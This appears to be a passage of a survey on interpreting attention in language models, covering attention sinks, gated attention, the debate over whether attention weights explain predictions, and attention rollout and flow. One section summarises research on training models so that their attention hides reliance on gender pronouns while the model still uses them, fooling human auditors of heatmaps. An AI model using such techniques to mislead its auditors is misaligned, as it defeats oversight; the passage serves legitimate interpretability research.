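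Work on newer models often starts instead by looking for heads that affect the output. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) replaces the activations of one head at a time during translation. In both Llama 3 and Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, it finds a single head in one layer that strongly influences the sentence structure of the output but only weakly influences which language the output is in. In a third model, mGPT, the most influential head affects both.

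*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies attention heads in Gemma 3 1B that handle links such as the one between "what" and the object missing after "chase" in "what did the dog chase?". Multiplying these heads' activations by 1.5 raised the model's accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 54.9%. Guessing gets 50%, so the model can barely do this task, and amplifying the heads helps a little.

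### Attention sinks

In current language models, the most common pattern by far is heavy attention to the first token. Vig noticed it in GPT-2, and Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named it in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. An attention sink is a token that receives much attention but passes on little information.

Xiao and colleagues discovered attention sinks while trying to save memory in long conversations. They ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book, keeping the keys and values of only the latest 1,024 tokens. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity dropped to 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the improvement came from having tokens at those positions rather than from their content.

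In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token gets more than 0.3 of its attention on average, over inputs of 64 tokens. They found sinks in 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. With random tokens as input, the figure for Llama 3 8B is still 91%. With one token repeated 64 times, it falls to 0%, because all positions in this model then hold identical vectors, so the first token cannot attract extra attention.

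These percentages depend on the threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses an average of 0.8 as its threshold and reports sinks in 46% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

### Why a head needs somewhere to put its attention

Suppose a head attends to negations, and the input has none. Its weights must still sum to 1. If all four tokens it can see get a score of 0, each receives a weight of 0.25, and the head adds the average of four irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If the first token instead always gets a score of 5, its weight is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 0.98, and the others get less than 0.01 each. If the first token also has a tiny value vector, the head adds almost nothing. When a negation does appear, with a score of 10, it receives more than 99% of the attention, so the head mostly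 adds the negation's value vector.

Measurements fit this account. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries. This gives them high attention scores because a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. With a query of length 10, a key of length 2 scores 18 if the cosine of the angle is 0.9, while a key of length 6 scores only 6 if the cosine is 0.1.

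Barbero and colleagues show that one head of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise the head is inactive and attends to the start token, a special marker that many models place before the text. In this head, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token the shortest.

The first position suits a sink because every later token can attend to it. To test whether sinks arise because the weights must sum to 1, Gu and colleagues trained small models that pass each score through a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and don't divide by the total. A head can then give every token a weight near 0. With softmax, 18% of heads in these models had a sink. With the sigmoid, fewer than 1% did, and when Gu and colleagues put the division back, 30% did. In models with a billion parameters, replacing softmax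 with undivided sigmoids cut the share from 45% to 2% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Barbero and colleagues suggest a reason so many heads are idle. Every attention layer mixes the tokens' vectors, and over many layers or long inputs the vectors could become too similar to tell apart. Idle heads slow the mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B from "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if they had removed the start token. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths, and found practically no sinks in those trained on 128 tokens at a time and far more in those trained on longer texts.

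The training experiment is the better evidence, because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. Barbero and colleagues found that leaving the token out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 in a small model that had always been trained with it. Sinks increase with model size in the Llama 3.1 family, which fits their theory, but these models differ in depth, width and number of heads all at once.

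It is less clear how models form attention sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) tracks Llama-2-7B layer by layer and finds that attention to the first token rises sharply around layer 2, where the vector at that position also suddenly becomes very long. It concludes that the long vector triggers the sink. Long vectors can't fully explain sinks, though, because other models have sinks without them. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) identifies the components responsible in GPT-2 and notes that each is missing from at least one other model that still has sinks.

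### Gates, learned sinks and registers

If heads only need a way to do nothing, designers can provide one. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model with an extra learned token at the start of every text. This token alone, rather than several ordinary ones, was then enough for the model to work with a short memory. Gu and colleagues gave each head a learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key, where 73% of heads had one. No head had a sink at the first token, and the loss hardly changed.

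In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each head in models of up to 15 billion parameters. The gate multiplies the head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, calculated from the attending token's vector. If these numbers are close to 0, the head contributes little, whichever tokens it attends to. With the gates, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8% on average, and from 83% to 4% in one layer.

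The gated models also scored better on standard benchmarks and handled long texts better. On a test with 128,000 tokens, one gated model scored 58.8, compared with 31.7 for the same model without gates. So a model can handle long texts without sinks if it has another way to silence its heads. Placing the gate on the value vectors instead shortened the very long vectors inside the model, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a sink doesn't require such vectors.

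Gates remove the stripe from the map, which makes idle heads harder to spot. In an ordinary model, a row with 0.95 on the first token means the head is probably idle. A gated head can give 0.7 to "dog" while its gate cancels nearly all of the output, so the head would look active from the map alone. A viewer for gated models would need to show the gate values as well.

Vision Transformers have a related problem, in that their attention maps often contain bright specks on patches of plain background, far from the object in the picture. Qiu and colleagues liken sinks to a 2023 finding by Timothée Darcet and others that some redundant patches serve as "registers" that store attention. Adding a few learned register tokens to the input, which belong to no part of the picture, makes the maps cleaner because these tokens take over the role of the background patches.

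### Reading a heatmap that contains a sink

A sink can make readers think that the first token or a comma is important to the model. It can also hide the differences between the other tokens, because the colour scale gives them all nearly the same pale shade. A common remedy is to delete the sink's column and renormalise each row by dividing its remaining weights by their sum. The table shows the row for "barked" in two made-up heads, before and after this step.

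| Attended token | Head A | Head A, renormalised | Head B | Head B, renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.90 | removed | 0.10 | removed |
| the | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| dog | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| barked | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Renormalising head A reveals a preference for "dog" that is hard to see in the raw map. The new weights are exactly those softmax would have given without the start token. But heads A and B now look identical, although B originally gave "dog" nine times as much weight. A reader of the renormalised map would think that A strongly connects verbs with their subjects, when it is nearly idle. Averaging many renormalised heads makes this worse, because idle heads count as much as active ones. Printing the removed share next to each row (0.90 for A and 0.10 for B) avoids the confusion. Another option is to keep the sink and weight attention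 by the size of the value vectors, which a later section covers.

The columns to delete aren't always obvious. In NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) finds sinks on language tags and punctuation, wherever they appear in the sentence, and recommends filtering them out before analysing the maps. A list of token types is enough to identify them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes additional, weaker sinks in 11 model families, which appear mainly in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

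Attention patterns are even harder to interpret in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), their attention sinks can move or vanish from one pass to the next.

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) calculates the average attention each token receives and calls a token a sink if its average is far above the mean. This rule reliably finds vertical stripes in the attention map, but not every stripe is a sink. In a film review, many tokens may attend to "not" because it changes the meaning of the sentence, and deleting that column would remove the most informative part of the map. A short value vector is a better sign that a token is a sink.

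Deleting a column from the picture is also different from deleting the token from the input. When Barbero and colleagues ran Gemma 7B without its start token, the model worked differently, so the maps became much smoother instead of keeping the same pattern with the remaining weights scaled up.

### Naming heads from pictures

Researchers usually base names such as "subject head" or "coreference head" on a few striking maps, and they print the clearest ones in their papers. Clark and colleagues say that their pictures show relations on which heads do particularly well. They list accuracies for the ten most common relations and for five more that they added because heads do well on them. They found that, for many other relations, the best head is only slightly more accurate than a fixed-offset baseline.

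A name can also describe a head's behaviour accurately on some inputs but not on others. Someone who tested the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B on ten sentences without apostrophes would classify it as a sink. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) measures how much individual heads help a model close the right number of brackets in code. Head 24 of layer 27 is one of the two most helpful heads when the code needs two closing brackets, but it pushes the model towards the wrong answer when the code needs three or four.

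A head can also look specialised by chance, because there are so many to choose from. Suppose each of BERT-Base's 144 heads finds the subject of a verb 30% of the time, and a researcher tests them all on 20 sentences and keeps the best. If the heads' errors are independent, the best head has a more than 90% chance of getting at least 11 right, so the researcher will probably report a "subject head" with an accuracy of 55% or higher. With 1,000 sentences, the best head would score only about 34%. Lucky finds from a handful of sentences are much more likely in Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads.

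Luck of this kind can't explain the gap of nearly 47 percentage points for direct objects in Clark and colleagues' study, which used a large collection of sentences. They also checked whether the model's design could produce such patterns without language training. They trained a small classifier to find each word's governing word from all the attention maps together, plus some information about the words themselves, and it was right 77% of the time. When they replaced all of BERT's weights except its embeddings with random ones, accuracy dropped to 30%, close to the 26% for always guessing the next word.

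A simple safeguard is to choose a single head on one set of sentences and measure its accuracy on another. In the imaginary example, the "subject head"'s accuracy would fall back to about 30% on the second set.

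## Does a high attention weight mean that a token mattered?

A head can reliably attend to subjects or objects and still have little effect on a given prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started the dispute over whether attention weights explain predictions. At the time, many papers highlighted the words with the largest weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's answer.

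Jain and Wallace mainly tested models much simpler than a Transformer. They used a bidirectional LSTM, a pair of recurrent networks like the pair in Bahdanau and colleagues' translation system, to produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then computed a weighted sum of these vectors, and a classifier turned the sum into an answer. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news articles, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions.

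"Attention is not Explanation" (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argues that if attention explains predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

### Agreement with other measures

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which show how much the prediction changes when one word is deleted. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If attention ranks the words A, B, C and the gradients rank them B, A, C, two of the three pairs agree and τ is 2/3 − 1/3 ≈ 0.33.

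For film reviews from IMDb, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, so about 68% of word pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. τ between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.30. For newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, τ with gradients was only 0.08 and 0.13. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. They suspect that the LSTM causes the low agreement, because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others.

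Weak agreement doesn't show which measure is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients or leave-one-out scores as the truth. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods for scoring inputs, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In the models Jain and Wallace tested, however, gradients and leave-one-out scores usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

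### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained models and left everything else unchanged. First they shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction, which was often tiny, even for texts where one word had originally received most of the attention.

Next they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but change the output by no more than 0.01 in classification (0.05 in question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 when the two sets fall on entirely different words. For many texts, they found weights close to this maximum.

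In one film review, the original attention weights highlight "waste", while the adversarial weights highlight "was". With either set of weights, the model gives a 0.01 probability that the review is positive. Jain and Wallace conclude that it's misleading to use the high weight on "waste" to present that word as the reason for the prediction.

Hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Changing the attention weights for these notes did change the prediction, probably because a few words in the note are enough to identify the diagnosis.

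### Why different weights can give the same output

One reason is that the vectors may be alike. If three words' vectors would push the output to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, any set of attention weights gives a result between 0.80 and 0.90. A recurrent network can produce such vectors by spreading the information from "waste" to its neighbours. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes an attempt to prevent this by training LSTMs to produce more varied vectors, which made the attention weights more faithful.

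Very different value vectors can also cancel out, so different attention weights can produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional values 1, −1 and 0. The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) give an output of 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, and so do the weights (0, 0, 1), although the two heatmaps highlight different tokens.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, work out when different attention weights can produce the same output from a Transformer head. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. A change to the weights leaves the output the same if the value vectors, each multiplied by the change in its weight, sum to zero. These changes form the null space.

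With n tokens and value vectors of d entries, a change in the weights must satisfy d equations to keep the output the same, and one more to keep the sum of the weights at 1. This leaves at least n − d − 1 independent directions in which the weights can move. In the example, 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the one direction is (1, 1, −2), so all weights of the form (t, t, 1 − 2t) give an output of 0. A BERT head has d = 64, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions, and any input of 66 or more tokens leaves at least one. For shorter inputs, different weights can give the same output only if the value vectors are related in a way that lets the changes cancel.

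The weights also can't be negative, which limits how much they can change. Softmax makes every weight larger than 0, so some change is always possible, but it may be very small. If the output in the example is 0.98, the first token's weight must lie between 0.98 and 0.99.

Attended tokens can matter even when a null space allows different attention weights to produce the same output. For example, with the weights (0.5, 0.5, 0), removing the second token and giving its weight to the first changes the output from 0 to 1. The head may also be unable to produce the alternative weights from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts weights as alternatives only if the head can compute them.

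Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that lies in the null space and call the remainder effective attention. In the example, the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the effective attention (0.25, −0.25, 0) both give an output of 0.5. In BERT, the heavy attention to [SEP] in the middle layers disappears from the effective attention. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the input.

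Effective attention is hard to interpret in a visualisation because its weights can be negative and need not sum to 1. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution. Effective attention can also misrepresent single tokens. In the example, the second token lowers the output by 0.2 (0.2 × −1), but its effective attention weight implies that it raises the output by 0.25 (−0.25 × −1).

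### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation experiments convincing but object to the altered weights. A model learns to compute its attention weights together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace altered only the weights. They also searched for new weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter aren't surprised that this search succeeded, because it could adjust one weight per token, or 179 for an average IMDb review, to reproduce a single number.

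They also argue that an explanation needn't be the only one. If a review contains both "awful" and "boring" and either would be enough for a negative verdict, highlighting only "awful" gives a correct but incomplete explanation. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might give sufficient reasons without listing them all, though they would prefer a model to highlight every plausible one. The argument applies less well to "waste" and "was", because "was" is no reason to dislike a film, and a reader can't tell from the heatmap whether its vector contains information from "waste".

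Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests of their own, using the same kind of LSTM. The table gives the results as F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1. SST is a collection of sentences from film reviews.

| Model and attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
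| Word-by-word model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word model, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word model, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained LSTMs that had to give every word the same weight. If such a model does just as well as one that learns its attention weights, the task doesn't need attention and can't be used to test whether attention explains anything. On the two news tasks, F1 fell by less than 0.01, so they dropped both tasks. One was the baseball and hockey task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest agreement between attention weights and gradients.

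**Random seeds.** They trained the same model eight times from different random starting values to see how much the attention weights vary from this alone. The weights varied little on SST but a great deal for patients without diabetes, which makes Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights less remarkable for those patients. A heatmap for these patients also depends partly on the random starting values, although each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model.

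"Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) took an LSTM's attention weights for each text and fixed them in a simpler model that processes every word separately. On all four tasks, this model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights do contain information about which words are useful.

This is weaker evidence about how the LSTM reached its predictions. The LSTM computes its attention weights after reading the whole text, so they may already reflect its prediction. If it attends to negative words whenever it has identified a review as negative, the weights give the simpler model a lot of information about the answer.

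The **adversarial training** experiment used a complete second model, trained to match the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible, instead of altering the weights separately for each text. The training objective is the total difference in predictions minus λ times the divergence between the two models' attention weights, where λ sets how much the divergence counts.

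On IMDb, an adversary with an average divergence of 0.615 (the maximum is 0.69) had an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower F1, but at 0.646 it fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is fairly easy to manipulate in most of these tasks, though much less so than Jain and Wallace's method suggested.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the adversaries' weights to the word-by-word model. On SST and IMDb, the model did much worse with these weights than with equal weights. They take this as a sign that ordinary training teaches attention something meaningful about the words that the adversaries' attention lacks. But the IMDb adversary classifies reviews as well as the original model, even though its attention is a poor guide to the words that matter, so a user who saw only its heatmaps would get the wrong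 idea of what it relies on.

They conclude that attention can still provide plausible explanations, but that researchers who want a single faithful explanation should be cautious.

### Removing the words with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard by asking only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever words those vectors represent. They test models that sort reviews and questions into five or ten categories. They set some weights to 0, renormalise the rest and check whether the model's answer changes.

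Removing the vector with the highest weight nearly always affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the main models, which attend to whole sentences in the final layer, 84% to 90% of texts kept the same chosen category after either removal. This may be because several sentences often contain evidence for the same category.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, from the highest attention weight down or from the highest gradient down, until the predicted category changed. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order. In recurrent models with attention over words, they often had to remove nearly all the vectors. In models without such mixing, the category changed after far fewer removals, and attention did about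 as well as gradients.

The comparison favours gradients in one respect, because attention weights have no sign and a high weight can belong to evidence against the chosen category. If a negative review praises the acting, for example, removing that praise strengthens the negative classification. The gradient order starts with the evidence that most supports the chosen category. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that attention might do better if importance meant influence towards any category, which they didn't test.

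### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, show that a developer can make attention misleading on purpose. They choose a set of forbidden words, such as "she" and "Mr", and penalise the model during training for attending to them. The penalty is −λ log(1 − m), where m is the total attention on forbidden words. It falls from 0.69λ when m is 0.5 to 0.01λ when m is 0.01.

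One task is to tell whether a biography describes a man or a woman, with labels based only on the pronouns. BERT gets 100% right with the pronouns and 72.8% without them. After training with a penalty on attention to the pronouns, the average attention from [CLS] to them fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but BERT was still right 99.9% of the time, so it must still have been using them. Penalising the head with the most attention to the pronouns, rather than the average, worked equally well, so checking the heads one by one wouldn't reveal that BERT relies on them.

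Pruthi and colleagues found two ways in which simpler models avoid the penalty. An LSTM copies the information to neighbouring words before the attention layer. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly 0, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model that can't pass information between words lengthens the vectors of the forbidden words. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much to the sum as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector.

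The paper also tested whether people notice the manipulation. Three graduate students looked at heatmaps from models that use gender to help distinguish surgeons from physicians. With ordinary attention, the students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With manipulated attention, the figure was 0%. They still rated the manipulated highlights as fairly trustworthy, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00 for the originals. The difference in perceived gender influence is large, but the sample is very small.

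Hiding attention sometimes reduced a model's performance. In translation from English to German, cutting the attention on the matching source words from 20.6% to 1.1% reduced the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6. The experiments show that a low weight on "she" doesn't prove that a hiring model ignores gender, especially if its developer knows that auditors will look at the weights. They don't show that ordinary training produces misleading attention.

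### From recurrent networks to language models

Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Serrano and Smith all studied text models, mostly recurrent, that lacked a Transformer's stacked self-attention. Pruthi and colleagues included BERT, but they modified it by blocking attention between forbidden and permitted words. Many of the later studies that Bibal and colleagues review also use LSTMs for text classification.

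Mixed vectors are a worse problem in Transformers, because every layer mixes them further. The null space also applies, since Brunner and colleagues derived it for Transformer heads. The numerical results don't carry over, because they come from models with one attention layer, where everything the classifier receives passes through a single weighted sum. In a Transformer, information can bypass a head through the residual stream or other heads, so changing one head may have less effect than changing an LSTM's only attention layer. Changing many heads at once can do far more damage, because the errors accumulate from layer to layer.

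Bibal and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Shikhar Vashishth and others that found that the role of attention depends on the model and the task. When a recurrent model classified a single text, attention worked much like a gate, and its weights couldn't be interpreted as an explanation. In self-attention networks and in tasks with two texts, such as translation, altering the learned weights made the models clearly worse. These models therefore depend on their attention weights, but the largest weight in a particular heatmap may still not mark the most important word.

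Researchers still disagree on this question. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which predicts the laws relevant to a court case, adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's position that attention offers one explanation among several. It also checks how predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed. Comparing this with the removal of random sentences, as Serrano and Smith did, helps to separate the effect of high attention from the effect of shortening the text.

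*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 0.011 of the attention when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages are too similar to predict whether the model would obey.

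The figures are averages over heads, so the result doesn't rule out that particular heads make the difference. In a model with 1,000 heads, if one head raised its attention to "Do not" from 0 to 0.5, the average would rise by only 0.0005.

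## How do attention rollout and attention flow trace attention back to the input?

A prediction depends on the attention weights of every layer, but a top-layer map shows only the last step. Attention rollout and attention flow combine the maps of all layers into one score per input token. Abnar and Zuidema wanted simple methods that need only the attention weights, so that people could apply them to any model with self-attention.

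Both methods treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the positions in each layer, with the input tokens at the bottom. Edges run from each node to the positions it attends to in the layer below. Rollout treats an edge's weight as the proportion of information that passes along it, while flow treats the weight as a capacity, the most information the edge can carry.

### Preparing the graph

Abnar and Zuidema first average the heads, so a layer with 12 heads gets a single attention map, A. They then account for the residual stream, which keeps the old vector at each position and adds the attention output to it. If V stands for the vectors at all positions, they write the new vectors as V + AV = (A + I)V, where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Each row of A + I sums to 2, so they divide by 2:

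Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

Every position therefore draws half of its content from itself, plus half of whatever attention it gives itself.

A made-up network with two layers, one head per layer and the tokens [CLS], a and b illustrates both methods. Each row lists the weights for the tokens in that order.

| Attending position | Layer 1, A | Layer 1, Â | Layer 2, A | Layer 2, Â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.2, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0) |
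| a | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

In layer 1, position a attends mostly to b. In layer 2, the top layer, [CLS] attends to position a with a weight of 0.8 and to b with a weight of 0. Raw attention in the top layer therefore doesn't show that [CLS] also receives information about b through position a.

### Rollout multiplies the layers

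Rollout scores token a by multiplying the weights along each path from [CLS] at the top down to a, then adding up the products. Only one path has a product above 0. It runs from [CLS] to position a (0.4) and from there to token a (0.6), so the score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For b, the path also runs through position a, and the score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The remaining 0.6 is the score for [CLS] itself.

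A model with 12 layers and 128 tokens has 128¹¹ paths between a top position and an input token, far too many to list. Multiplying the matrices computes the same sum:

Rollout = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁

The matrices for upper layers must go on the left of the product. In the example, the [CLS] row of Â₂Â₁ is (0.6, 0.24, 0.16), as before. Multiplying in the opposite order would give (0.6, 0.4, 0), which wrongly assigns b a weight of zero.

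Without the identity matrix, the [CLS] row of A₂A₁ is (0.2, 0.16, 0.64), which puts b far ahead of a. More generally, suppose attention contributes a share λ of each layer's output and the residual stream contributes 1 − λ. The rollout scores are then 0.8λ(1 − 0.8λ) for a and (0.8λ)² for b, so a ranks first until λ reaches 0.625, where the scores are equal, and b ranks first above that. The attention maps contain no information about the right value of λ, so the ranking of the two tokens in this network depends on the value assumed.

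### Flow looks for the bottleneck

Attention flow uses the same graph but asks how much could pass from [CLS] to an input token if each weight were the capacity of a pipe. No pipe may carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters a node in the middle must leave it again. Computer scientists call this a maximum-flow problem and have standard algorithms for it. (DeRose and colleagues' viewer, Attention Flows, doesn't solve one.)

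The edges on the route from [CLS] to token a have capacities of 0.4 and 0.6, so the maximum flow is 0.4. Both edges on the route to b have a capacity of 0.4, so the maximum flow is also 0.4. The table compares the scores for the top [CLS] position.

| Method | [CLS] | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Product of the maps without the identity | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
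| Attention rollout | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Attention flow | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The flow scores add up to 1.4 because each token's flow is calculated separately, so both a and b can use the full capacity of the pipe from [CLS] to position a. Flow scores are therefore not shares of a total, unlike rollout scores, which always sum to 1.

With two layers, the flow to a token is the sum of the bottlenecks on all its paths. With three layers, this sum can be too high, because paths can share a pipe. Suppose [CLS] has a pipe of capacity 0.3 to a node, which connects to two other nodes through pipes of capacity 0.5. Each of these connects to the same token through a pipe of capacity 0.9. Both paths have a bottleneck of 0.3, which adds up to 0.6, but only 0.3 can get through the pipe they share.

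Long paths can count for much less in rollout than in flow. A path of ten edges, each with a weight of 0.5, contributes about 0.001 to rollout but can carry up to 0.5 in flow. Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its scores over a set of tokens, while rollout is more focused.

### What the calculations cost

Abnar and Zuidema state that, for n tokens and d layers, rollout takes O(d·n²) steps and flow takes O(d²·n⁴). The rollout figure applies to computing a single row, such as the one for [CLS], because multiplying one row by a matrix takes n² multiplications. Computing the whole rollout matrix takes d·n³ with ordinary matrix multiplication. With 12 layers and 128 tokens, that is about 25 million multiplications for the whole matrix, compared with about 200,000 for one row.

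A modern computer can easily compute either, but flow is slower. In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) measured 0.15 seconds for rollout and 2.3 seconds for flow on a ten-word sentence. By the stated formula, doubling the length of the text could multiply the time for flow by 16. Flow algorithms are also hard to run in parallel, whereas rollout multiplies matrices, which graphics processors are built to do.

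### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a task where it is clear which word should matter. They trained a small Transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb has to agree with "key", not the nearer noun "cabinets". The model had six layers of eight heads and no mask, and it was right 96% of the time.

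They ranked the tokens by importance using blank-out, which replaces one token at a time with a placeholder for unknown words and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. They then compared this ranking with the [CLS] row of each method, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the averages over 2,000 test sentences.

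| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, which the classifier uses for its prediction, both methods agree with blank-out much better than raw attention does. But raw attention in layer 1 scores 0.69, almost as high as either method at its best. When Abnar and Zuidema used gradients instead of blank-out as the standard, raw attention scored 0.53 in layer 1, compared with 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow in layer 6. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading the upper layers' raw maps on their own, but weaker evidence for combining the layers. One advantage of rollout and flow is that one can use the top layer without knowing in advance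 which raw map to trust.

The low scores of 0.32 in layer 1 are a side effect of adding the identity matrix. With only one layer to work with, the methods only halve the [CLS] row and add 0.5 to the entry for [CLS] itself. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from [CLS] moving to the top of the ranking. Leaving [CLS] out of the comparison would remove this effect.

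The results were much weaker for DistilBERT, which Abnar and Zuidema tested on 100 sentences from film reviews. In the top layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, and none of those reported for other layers was above 0.13. Correlations this low make all three methods poor guides to the gradients. The verb task may be easier to explain because the answer usually depends on one noun, while several words can affect the sentiment of a review.

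Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", rollout and flow both gave a higher score to the person who matched the model's choice between "his" and "her". In "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", only flow did. They suggest that flow's looser treatment of the weights is an advantage, because rollout follows the proportions strictly even though they rest on many simplifying assumptions. Two sentences are too few to settle this, but flow's somewhat higher correlations with gradients also support it.

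### What the graph leaves out

Averaging the heads assumes that they all matter equally. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, give an example where this hides the decisive token. They used RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to classify the sentiment of short texts. It rated "John is a good killer" as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji changed the rating to positive, with a probability of 0.59. In the version with the emoji, "killer" still had the highest flow of all the ordinary tokens, and the emoji had little. When they calculated the flow for each head separately, however, they found heads whose flow went entirely to the emoji.

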